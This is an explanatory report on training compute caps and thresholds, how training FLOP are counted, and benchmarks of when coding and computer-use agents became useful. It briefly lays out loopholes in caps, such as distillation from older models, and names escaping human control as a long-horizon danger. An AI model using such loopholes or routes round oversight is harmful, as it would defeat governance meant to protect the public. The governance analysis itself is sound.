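# Training compute caps and the compute at which AI agents became useful

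## What a training compute cap limits and how FLOP are counted

A training compute cap bans training any AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The cap applies to the total FLOP over a whole training run, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that an Nvidia A100, a common chip, can do 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about a hundred years, which is why developers use thousands at once.

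At least one cap has been drafted as a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to work on AI far more capable than humans until someone knows how to make it safe.

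The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and once training has finished, the dangerous model already exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post, adds that containment may be impossible by then. Training compute can be calculated in advance because a developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data before starting, and an inspector with access to the chips can check the total during the run. Scher and colleagues cite an arms control precedent from 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, a limit that left less to argue about than a word like "excessive" would have.

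Training compute only roughly tracks capability. A model with good data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more FLOP, and the compute needed for a given skill keeps falling.

### Caps and regulatory thresholds

Most of the compute lines now in law are regulatory thresholds, which allow a developer to train a model above the line but impose legal duties if it does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the duties that follow from that presumption. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July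 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Heim and Koessler value compute for nearly the same reasons as MIRI: it correlates with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be verified by outsiders such as cloud providers. But they conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, and that evaluations of the finished model would then determine which safeguards it needs. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the regulator can drop the requirements later.

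A cap has little or no second stage, unlike a threshold that triggers closer examination. MIRI's draft lets its technical body change the limit and grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, but for an ordinary model, training compute alone determines whether it is allowed. A threshold works if most of the models worth examining fall above it, but a cap works only if no model trained below it can gain the dangerous skill. MIRI acknowledges that no one knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and describes its own cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

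One document can also combine a ban above one compute threshold with regulation above a lower one. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a "Moratorium Threshold" above which AI systems are forbidden and a "Danger Threshold" above which states regulate them. By contrast, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty whose compute threshold only triggers oversight and audits.

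| Training compute (FLOP) | Who set or proposed the line |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission; MIRI, for post-training of existing models |
| 10^24 | MIRI |
| 10^25 | European Union, AI Act |
| 10^26 | United States, Executive Order 14110; California, SB 53 |

Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is "general-purpose" at all. This classification is much less serious than systemic risk. The American executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The figure for California comes from a reader's comment under MIRI's post. The thresholds under discussion range from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

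### Which parts of an AI agent take training compute

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes a huge amount of text and other data, split into short pieces called tokens, and learns to predict the next token. Its knowledge is stored in parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time.

Post-training is all the training after pre-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

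A scaffold is ordinary software around the finished model, so writing one takes no training compute. It lets the model run commands, read files or click on a screen. It also stores notes between steps and gives the model the result of each action so it can choose the next one.

Inference means running the trained model. Each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter in use, so the total grows with the length of the answer and of any reasoning before it.

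A cap on training compute directly limits the first two of these but not the others, so an agent's capability can still rise after its training FLOP have stopped rising. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason why the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because limits on inference would need more invasive controls, and they want to stop training early enough that nobody has to impose them.

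### Counting from parameters and tokens

For language models the standard estimate of training compute is a short product:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token twice if the model sees it twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from the research organisation that maintains the most widely used database of AI models, explains the factor of 6. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, or about 4, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

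Meta's Llama 3.1-405B makes a convenient example, because Meta published its weights and the size is in the name. It has 405 billion parameters, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for the Llama 3 models. The sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

the same figure that Epoch AI has in its list of models above 10^25. Llama 3.1-405B is therefore nearly four times over the European line and 38 times over MIRI's cap.

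All of Llama's parameters are active for every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design instead, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes about a tenth as much compute to train per token as a model of the same size that uses all its parameters, so estimating training compute from total parameter count can give a figure that is far too high. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text being processed, though this is usually a small omission for ordinary pretraining.

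### Estimates for models whose makers publish less

Most of the companies with the strongest models disclose neither N nor D. Outsiders then have three other routes.

One way to estimate training FLOP is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed the run actually achieved. Epoch does this for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. With a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilisation, so a wrong guess there causes only a limited error. The number format, which Epoch also had to assume, matters more because chips do arithmetic faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

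Training compute can also be estimated from cost, though more roughly. If a company reveals what a run cost, dividing that figure by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which can then be converted into FLOP. Epoch estimated that Mistral Large, a French model, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on a known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway.

When even that is missing, Epoch imputes compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. To test this method, Epoch hid the known compute of models and imputed it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

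The individual results are worth a look:

- DeepSeek-V2 came out at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 1.0 × 10^24.
- Qwen-2 came out at 3.4 × 10^24 against 3.0 × 10^24.
- Qwen-2.5 72B came out at 1.5 × 10^25 against 7.9 × 10^24.
- The largest Llama 3 model, the one in the worked example, came out at 2.6 × 10^25 against 3.8 × 10^25.

So the method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold when its true compute was below it, and would have put DeepSeek-V2 well above MIRI's cap when it was right at the cap. Such overestimates are expected for models that got more skill out of each FLOP than the models used to fit the curve. Epoch, aware of the problem, restricted the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to impute the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. It doesn't use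 the method for reasoning models such as o1.

Imputed compute figures are also estimated from how well the model performs, so using them as evidence of how much compute that performance requires would be circular. Epoch warns against including them in analyses that compare compute with skill.

Epoch attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers a range from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which includes three of the four lines in the table. Developers can estimate their own compute far more precisely, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, expects them to be accurate to within 30%.

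### What belongs in the count

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler (2024) wanted to count only pretraining. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure again each time one of many parties fine-tuned the same model. But they reported that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Leaving these out may be tolerable when a threshold serves as a filter, but under a cap it would let developers make large improvements that don't count toward the limit. MIRI's draft accordingly defines a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training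 of models that predate the agreement.

The European Commission's approach to modified models is far looser than MIRI's. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, as a rule of thumb, the Commission holds someone who modifies another company's model responsible for it when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times what MIRI would permit.

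Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, raises the count in a less obvious way. For the purposes of its 10^25 line the Commission includes the computation that generates such data, unless the data are publicly accessible, and it includes the samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Combined with the costs per token above, this gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose a model writes its own practice material and learns once from the tenth that is kept. Each kept token then costs 6 FLOP per parameter to learn from and 20 to produce, 26 in all, and a count of the learning alone would miss more than three quarters of it. (For the 10^23 line the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters. The same model can therefore have two different totals under one law.)

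The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The smaller model picks up much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe a "distillation loophole" and would count the teacher's training too. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which, by their account, V3 partly learned. They cite an earlier Commission draft in support of counting teachers, but the guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 exempt the training of a parent model.

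If a developer used Llama 3.1-405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, the Commission would count the roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the text, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama. Casper and colleagues would also exclude Llama's training compute, because they exempt open resources that already exist, but they would count the training compute of a teacher model that the developer had trained and kept private.

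Under a cap, the obvious models to distill from are those trained before it. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 of these were above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Their definition of a training run covers processes that adjust a model's parameters and does not mention generating data. The 10^24 cap alone would therefore not prevent distillation from these models. The obstacle would be the approval procedure, in which inspectors see the training data and code of every run above 10^22 FLOP and permit only listed techniques.

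Number formats are a smaller source of confusion. The Commission and Epoch count every operation equally, whatever its precision. MIRI's draft also counts low-precision operations equally, but converts high-precision operations to their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher total. The earlier draft treaty defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run, because they use fewer bits.

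Epoch's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main training figure. This probably makes little difference for models up to 2024. For later models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, the main figure may be too low to compare with a legal threshold that includes post-training.

### 10^24 FLOP in chips, days and dollars

MIRI estimates that a training run at its cap would cost around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chips, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 of the older H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. With the same arithmetic and utilisation, this cluster would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

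Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic, training would take about four years instead of 730 days. Training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 1,000 H100s would need 12 days for 10^24 FLOP, and 100,000 would need 12 days for 10^26. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the European threshold corresponds to about 10 million dollars, the American thresholds to about 100 million, and 10^27 FLOP to a billion.

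These prices change. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. MIRI's figure, from less than two years later, scales down to roughly 100,000 dollars for the same compute. Different assumptions about the arithmetic may explain part of that gap, but a fixed number of FLOP tends to get cheaper over time, so more people can afford a run just below any given cap.

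Existing models can help show whether such a run could produce anything worth forbidding. AI agents write and test software or operate a computer over many steps without human help. There is a dated record of their abilities, and many of them have at least a rough estimate of training compute. The question is whether useful agents first appeared above or below these limits, and how long the answer holds.

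## How useful coding and computer use are measured

Whether the first useful agents were trained with more or less compute than a cap allows depends on what counts as useful. Developers mostly measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Faults in a benchmark lead to errors in a cap based on it. If a benchmark rejects good work, the first model to reach a given score appears later and is probably larger, because the leading models have mostly grown over time. The estimate of the compute at which useful agents first appeared is then too high, and a cap set just below it is too loose. A benchmark that accepts bad work makes the estimate too low and the cap stricter than necessary.

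### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer later resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring, which uses two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model doesn't see any of these tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

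Most of these issues need only small fixes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that the human-written patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. So a score of 50% means the model can write a short fix that passes the tests for half of these issues.

Passing the tests doesn't mean that the project would accept the fix. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for their accepting only 68% of the original human patches. This suggests that a model that scores 50% writes an acceptable patch about a quarter of the time. METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit on ability, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback. But the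 score overstates how often agents produce finished work, so a calibration based on it will tend to underestimate the compute at which they became useful.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct solutions. The audit covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes.

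That share of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI once gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". If the 82 problems are unsolvable, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The distortion is milder in the middle of the scale. A model that scores 42% has solved half of the sound problems, so using a score of 50% to mark when models could solve half gives a date that is somewhat too late.

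The audit also found contamination: models had been trained on some of the problems and answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory, in some cases the whole patch. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, which is worth about six points on the benchmark. Contamination raises scores, which makes the compute at first appearance look too low. All three models date from late 2025, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization helped the first models that reached 50%. Newer models have had more chances to learn the answers, which could make the compute needed for a given score appear to fall faster than it does.

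OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The scoring is much the same: the new feature must pass its tests and existing functions must keep working. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. (An automated review with a human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.)

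Overly strict tests and missing instructions lower scores on SWE-bench Pro, while tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete work pass. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of all tasks must be broken ones that it passed. The net effect on a calibration is unclear, which is a good reason not to base one on this benchmark.

### Terminal-Bench

A terminal is a text window in which a user controls a computer by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on training agents for such work, describes Terminal-Bench as 89 hand-made tasks that people have checked. They include compiling code, training a model and repairing a badly configured system. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated copy of a computer to work in, a reference solution and tests that inspect the result. An agent's score is the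 share of tasks whose tests it passes.

This covers more of a programmer's job than fixing issues does, but it has only 89 tasks, so each one is worth more than a percentage point. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that tasks in existing benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of competence at routine work, and a calibration based on it could date that competence too early. Comparing models also requires running them with the same scaffold. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) keeps the model fixed and tries to improve the scaffold, starting from the official one, with which GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks.

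### OSWorld

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, in programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. The agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both. It replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and then sees the result. At the end, a script checks the state of the machine, for example whether Amazon's cookies have been deleted from the browser.

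Computer science students who had never used the software completed 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. People who use the software every day would presumably do better. The best model in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% with the text list, and no model got above 6% from screenshots alone. Very low scores mean little, because 30 of the tasks are deliberately impossible and the correct answer is to say so. An agent that called every task impossible would score 8%.

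Epoch AI interprets a nearly perfect score as the ability to do simple, realistic tasks like adding page numbers to a document, a modest achievement by office standards.

Changes to the tasks are a bigger problem for a calibration. XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, fixed more than 300 issues for a version called OSWorld-Verified. Epoch reports that this July 2025 update affected most task instructions and that about 10% have changed since. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live data from the internet. Developers may leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, but this can change a score by only about two points.

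OSWorld scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not comparable. Repairs to broken tasks would tend to raise scores, which would make the early models look weaker than they were and the calibration's figure too high. But some repairs may have closed loopholes and lowered scores, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

OSWorld 2.0 is a different benchmark from the original OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours. It has two scores, one for tasks completed in full and one for the average share of checkpoints met. Treating a 50% score on OSWorld 2.0 as equivalent to 50% on the original would date computer-use skill much too late.

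### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI ability by the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The 228 tasks in the current set are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take humans from a second to more than 20 hours.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling choices, the curve is equivalent to

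chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

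METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as the time an agent can run alone, because agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task of length h. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the code, like a freelancer in the first week, and somebody who knew the project would need less time.

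The horizon is measured on self-contained tasks that a program can score, and agents do worse on messier work. It therefore overstates how well agents do real jobs, and a calibration based on it underestimates the compute they need. The measure also covers a limited range of skills. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. By that ratio, a model with a one-hour horizon in software would have one of 36 to 90 seconds on a desktop, a little shorter than the median OSWorld task.

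The longest time horizons are the least reliable. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, and people have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Other reasonable measurement choices also tend to lower recent 50% horizons. This suggests that models reached very long horizons later than the headline figures indicate, and probably at higher compute. The horizons of models from before late 2025 are much less sensitive to these choices.

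### Four levels of competence

For comparing agents with caps, two levels of coding and two of computer use are practical:

- **Half of SWE-bench Verified:** the model solves about 50% of the problems, with whatever scaffold the tester names.
- **A one-hour time horizon:** the model has a 50% horizon of at least one hour on METR's tasks.
- **A first working demonstration of computer use:** a developer releases a model that operates an ordinary desktop from screenshots, and outsiders can see it finish some tasks.
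- **Half of OSWorld:** the model completes 50% of the original tasks or of OSWorld-Verified, with the version stated.

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is far enough below the ceiling that broken tests don't dominate the result, and a model can't reach it without finding its way around unfamiliar code. An hour-long task requires a plan and some correction of mistakes, and it is well within the range that METR can measure.

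It is debatable whether either level counts as useful. In early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. An agent at these levels can complete whole tasks, which is what matters for a cap on autonomous agents, but it may not save an expert any time.

A demonstration has no passing score, and its date depends on when a company chooses to release something. It shows that the skill existed by then, perhaps in a form too unreliable for anyone to use. A score of 50% on OSWorld, which is about 69% of the students' score, is a firmer test.

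A stricter user could reasonably ask for 80% success, since someone has to check all the work of an agent that fails half the time. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% success or more. No current benchmark can measure such high reliability on long tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied and almost error-free tasks for each range of task lengths.

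On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no link between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded. "Can do a 500-dollar job" therefore doesn't define a level of difficulty, which makes paid work harder to use as a test of usefulness. A threshold of an eight-hour working day would be easier to interpret, but whether Claude Opus 4.6 reaches it depends on which tasks METR includes.

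### How the date moves with the level

The table gives the first model to reach each level among those that METR (2026) re-estimated in January 2026, with its 95% interval.

| 50% time horizon required | First model in METR's table | Estimate in minutes | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | GPT-4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | March 2023 |
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (32 to 106) | February 2025 |
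| 2 hours | o3 | 121 (74 to 201) | April 2025 |
| 3 hours | GPT-5 | 214 (117 to 480) | August 2025 |
| 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | November 2025 |
| 8 hours | none | | |

Someone who is satisfied with three-minute tasks would say that useful agents arrived with GPT-4. Someone who wants five hours would say late 2025, and would calibrate a cap on a model from a different generation. Reliability matters about as much as length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour at 50% in February 2025, and the 70 minutes that Claude Opus 4.6 manages at 80% came a year later. (An earlier model may have passed an hour at 80%, so the delay could be shorter.)

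These dates are approximate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon is almost exactly one hour, but its interval runs from about half an hour to almost two hours. On METR's previous set of tasks, its horizon was 56 minutes, just under the one-hour threshold. On those tasks o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 would have been the first model in the table to pass two hours. METR then changed both the tasks and the software that runs them, which moved the date when a model first passed two hours from August to April 2025.

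The table also predates a March 2026 correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. It makes sense to treat the one-hour level as a range from half an hour to two hours, and to check whether a conclusion about a cap holds at both ends.

### Useful skill and dangerous skill

None of these levels marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, because a model can have the useful skill without the dangerous one, or the reverse. Still, useful and dangerous skills overlap somewhat. OpenAI says that measurements of ability inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, and describes tracking autonomous software engineering as an important part of the framework. METR's tasks include cybersecurity and machine learning, which makes its horizon more relevant to danger than a set of Python bug fixes.

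Reliability is one reason agents may become dangerous before they become useful, and at lower compute, when misuse needs only one success in many attempts. A developer has little use for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, but a criminal who can aim it at 20 separate targets has a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

Other dangers would require an agent to do much more than one-hour tasks. An agent that gets 98% of single steps right completes a 50-step plan only 36% of the time if every step must work. To run a long research programme or escape human control, an AI system would have to recover from its own errors over weeks, and these benchmarks contain no tasks that long.

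Anyone who proposes a cap therefore has to say which skill it targets. MIRI wants to prevent AI far more capable than humans, so a coding agent trained on less than 10^24 FLOP wouldn't by itself defeat that purpose, although it might help researchers find better algorithms, which would weaken the cap. A government might instead adopt the same cap to prevent anyone from building autonomous hacking agents. In that case, the cap would fail if an agent trained on less than 10^24 FLOP could break into networks.

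## GPT-4: what better scaffolds added to a fixed model

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold and 21 times MIRI's cap. GPT-4 Turbo followed in November 2023. Epoch's estimate for Turbo, 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is less certain because Epoch imputed it from benchmark scores. METR (2024) thinks Turbo probably has a different base model, so it is safer to compare scaffolds on one model at a time. Each version's weights stayed the same once OpenAI had finished it, but other people kept writing scaffolds for it.

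### AutoGPT and other early agents

The best-known early scaffold was AutoGPT, which topped GitHub's trending list in April 2023. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The user types a goal, and the program prompts GPT-4 to split it into sub-tasks, put them in order and store them in a memory. GPT-4 then carries them out in a loop, with access to the internet.

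METR ran the August 2023 release on a set of moderately easy tasks, and it did noticeably worse than a simple agent that had the same model, a short prompt and only the ability to run Bash and Python commands. Some of the problems with early agents were mundane. Another public scaffold performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hung.

A harder problem was that GPT-4 recovered badly from its own mistakes. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) later measured this in *SWE-agent*, using GPT-4 Turbo to edit files. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. A to-do list doesn't help an agent much in recovering from errors. In one early study that Davidson and colleagues review, agents could search a file system for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. METR's time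 horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 fits these results.

### One model, three ways to work on SWE-bench

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same software issues with three scaffolds. They used the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes.

| Scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo | Full set | Lite | Average cost on Lite, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
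| Retrieval only | 1.31% | 2.67% | 0.13 |
| Plain shell | no figure | 11.00% | 1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | 1.67 |

With retrieval only, a search program picks the files whose words best match the issue. The model reads them and writes a patch in one reply, without running the code. With the plain shell, the model types a Linux command, sees the output and chooses the next command. SWE-agent gives the model the shell plus commands written for language models rather than people.

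On Lite, these percentages amount to 8, 33 and 54 solved tasks. So more than half of the rise came simply from a loop in which the model could look around and test its work. The special commands brought another 21 tasks. They change each stage of a repair, and Yang and colleagues removed or altered them one at a time to see what each was worth:

- To find the right code, the agent can search file names, a single file or a whole folder. The scaffold lists at most 50 hits, and if there are more it asks for a narrower query. Without these commands the score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 15.7%.
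- To read a file, the agent opens a window of up to 100 numbered lines and scrolls. Showing the whole file at once gave 12.7%, and a window of 30 lines gave 14.3%.
- To change the code, a single command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file and shows the model the error. Without the edit command the score was 10.3%, and with the command but no checker it was 15.0%.
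- To keep the model's input short, the scaffold reduces every output except the last five to a single line. Keeping the full history gave 15.0%.

Each percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller drops could be noise. But a search tool that showed hits one by one, as editors for humans do, clearly lowered the score, to 12.0%, which was worse than having no search tool. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every hit until it ran out of budget or room in its input.

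A scaffold can also change which model looks better. With retrieval only, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full set, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's share. With SWE-agent, whose interface Yang and colleagues had tuned for GPT-4 Turbo, Opus solved 10.46%, less than GPT-4 Turbo. They also tried Llama 3, but its input limit of 8,000 tokens left too little room for a long series of actions, whatever commands the interface offered.

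About half of SWE-agent's failures on Lite were patches that were wrong or too narrow, according to an automatic classification. Another 23% were runs of failed edits, which a better interface could still reduce. By August 2024 other developers had built scaffolds that scored higher. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a tenfold range in GPT-4's scores on Lite, from 2.7% to 28.3%, with the highest score coming from a scaffold called CodeR. The lowest score matches the retrieval result for GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI's "GPT-4" seems to include Turbo, and the range may cover more than one version of the model.

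### Turning a scaffold gain into training compute

Percentage points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another, and neither says much about a limit in FLOP. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask how much more training compute would have given the same rise. Start with a model trained on C FLOP and record its score. Add the enhancement and record the new score. Then find C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the new score without the enhancement, assuming that both training runs spend their compute as efficiently as possible. The result is

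compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that score as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running their own experiments. These scores mostly allow only a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. Their main example for agents is LATS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action, tests the code each one produces and goes back to the most promising. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 10. LATS used about 80 times as much inference. For a question-answering benchmark, they estimate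 a gain of around 400 by drawing a line through two data points, and they call this estimate very uncertain.

Most of the enhancements in their survey, which also covers prompting and fine-tuning, were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. But the gains depend heavily on the task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and search engine, improved as much on factual and mathematical questions as it would have with more than 20 times the training compute, but didn't improve on translation.

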